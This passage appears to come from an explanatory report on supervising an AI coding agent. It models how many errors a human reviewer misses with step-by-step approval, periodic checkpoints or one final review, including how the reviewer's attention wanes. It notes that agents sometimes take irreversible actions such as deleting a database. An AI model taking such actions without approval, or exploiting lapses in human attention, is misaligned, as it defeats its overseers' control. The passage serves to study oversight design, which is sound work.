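This result depends on the errors being independent. If a single misunderstanding typically causes four errors at once, the average could still be 2, but only about 39% of runs would contain any errors. The programmer would see more error-free runs and a few very bad ones.

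She can check the work in three ways:

- **Step by step:** she spends 30 seconds on each of the 200 steps.
- **Five checkpoints:** she stops the agent after every 40 steps and spends 6 minutes on each review.
- **One final review:** she spends 20 minutes on the finished page.

We first assume that she catches 70% of errors whichever way she checks, and that errors don't affect later steps. Under these assumptions, all three methods leave an average of 0.6 errors in the finished page, so the final review is the best choice because it takes 20 minutes, compared with 30 for checkpoints and 100 for checking step by step.

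In reality, agents build on their earlier work. If an early step treats prices in cents as prices in euros, the code for discounts, sorting and delivery may all repeat the mistake. Suppose an error causes one further fault for every 20 later steps until she catches it, and that she has to find each of those faults separately. (To keep the calculation simple, the further faults don't cause any more, and she gets only one chance to catch each fault.)

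Her attention may also fall. Suppose that, when checking step by step, she catches 70% of faults in the first 50 steps but 20% in the remaining 150. This is roughly the same proportional decline as Anthropic's testers showed, but from a much higher starting point.

| Average number of faults missed | Step by step | Five checkpoints | One final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors don't spread, attention is steady | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
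| Errors spread, attention is steady | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Errors don't spread, attention falls over many approvals | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Errors spread and attention falls over many approvals | 5.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

When one error leads to others, checking early prevents later faults. Checking at five points gives most of the benefit of checking every step and takes less than a third of the time. If the supervisor's attention also declines as she works, checking every step becomes the worst method instead of the best, because she misses most of the later errors and most of the faults they cause.

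She might not notice the decline, because the work would seem to be going faster. If she spends only 5 seconds on each of the last 150 steps, her total time falls from 100 minutes to about 38, which a manager who measured only her time would see as an improvement.

The checkpoints do well partly because the example assumes her attention is as good at the fifth as at the first. It also assumes she stays attentive throughout a 20-minute final review of 200 steps. If she catches only half the faults in that review, she misses about 6, as many as when checking step by step with falling attention. No experiment described here has measured these hit rates for the same agent and errors under all three arrangements.

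Counting repair time also changes which method is faster. If errors spread and her attention is steady, she finds about 8.4 faults in a final review but only 4.4 at the checkpoints, because she stops more errors before they spread. If each repair takes 5 minutes, the final review takes a total of 62 minutes and the checkpoints take 52. This could help explain why planned stops saved time in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

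Evenly spaced checkpoints make sense in the example because every step is equally likely to go wrong and to affect later ones. In real work, some steps matter more. The programmer would do better to stop the agent as soon as it has chosen where prices come from and what currency they are in, before it writes code that depends on those choices. If she makes the choices herself, the checkpoint is collaborative, and she will know what a correct price looks like when she reviews the rest.

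A checkpoint can't undo a deleted database or an email to a customer, so those actions need approval beforehand. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its data from other companies' agents were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 200 steps would contain one or two. A supervisor could examine each of them properly if something reliably flagged them.
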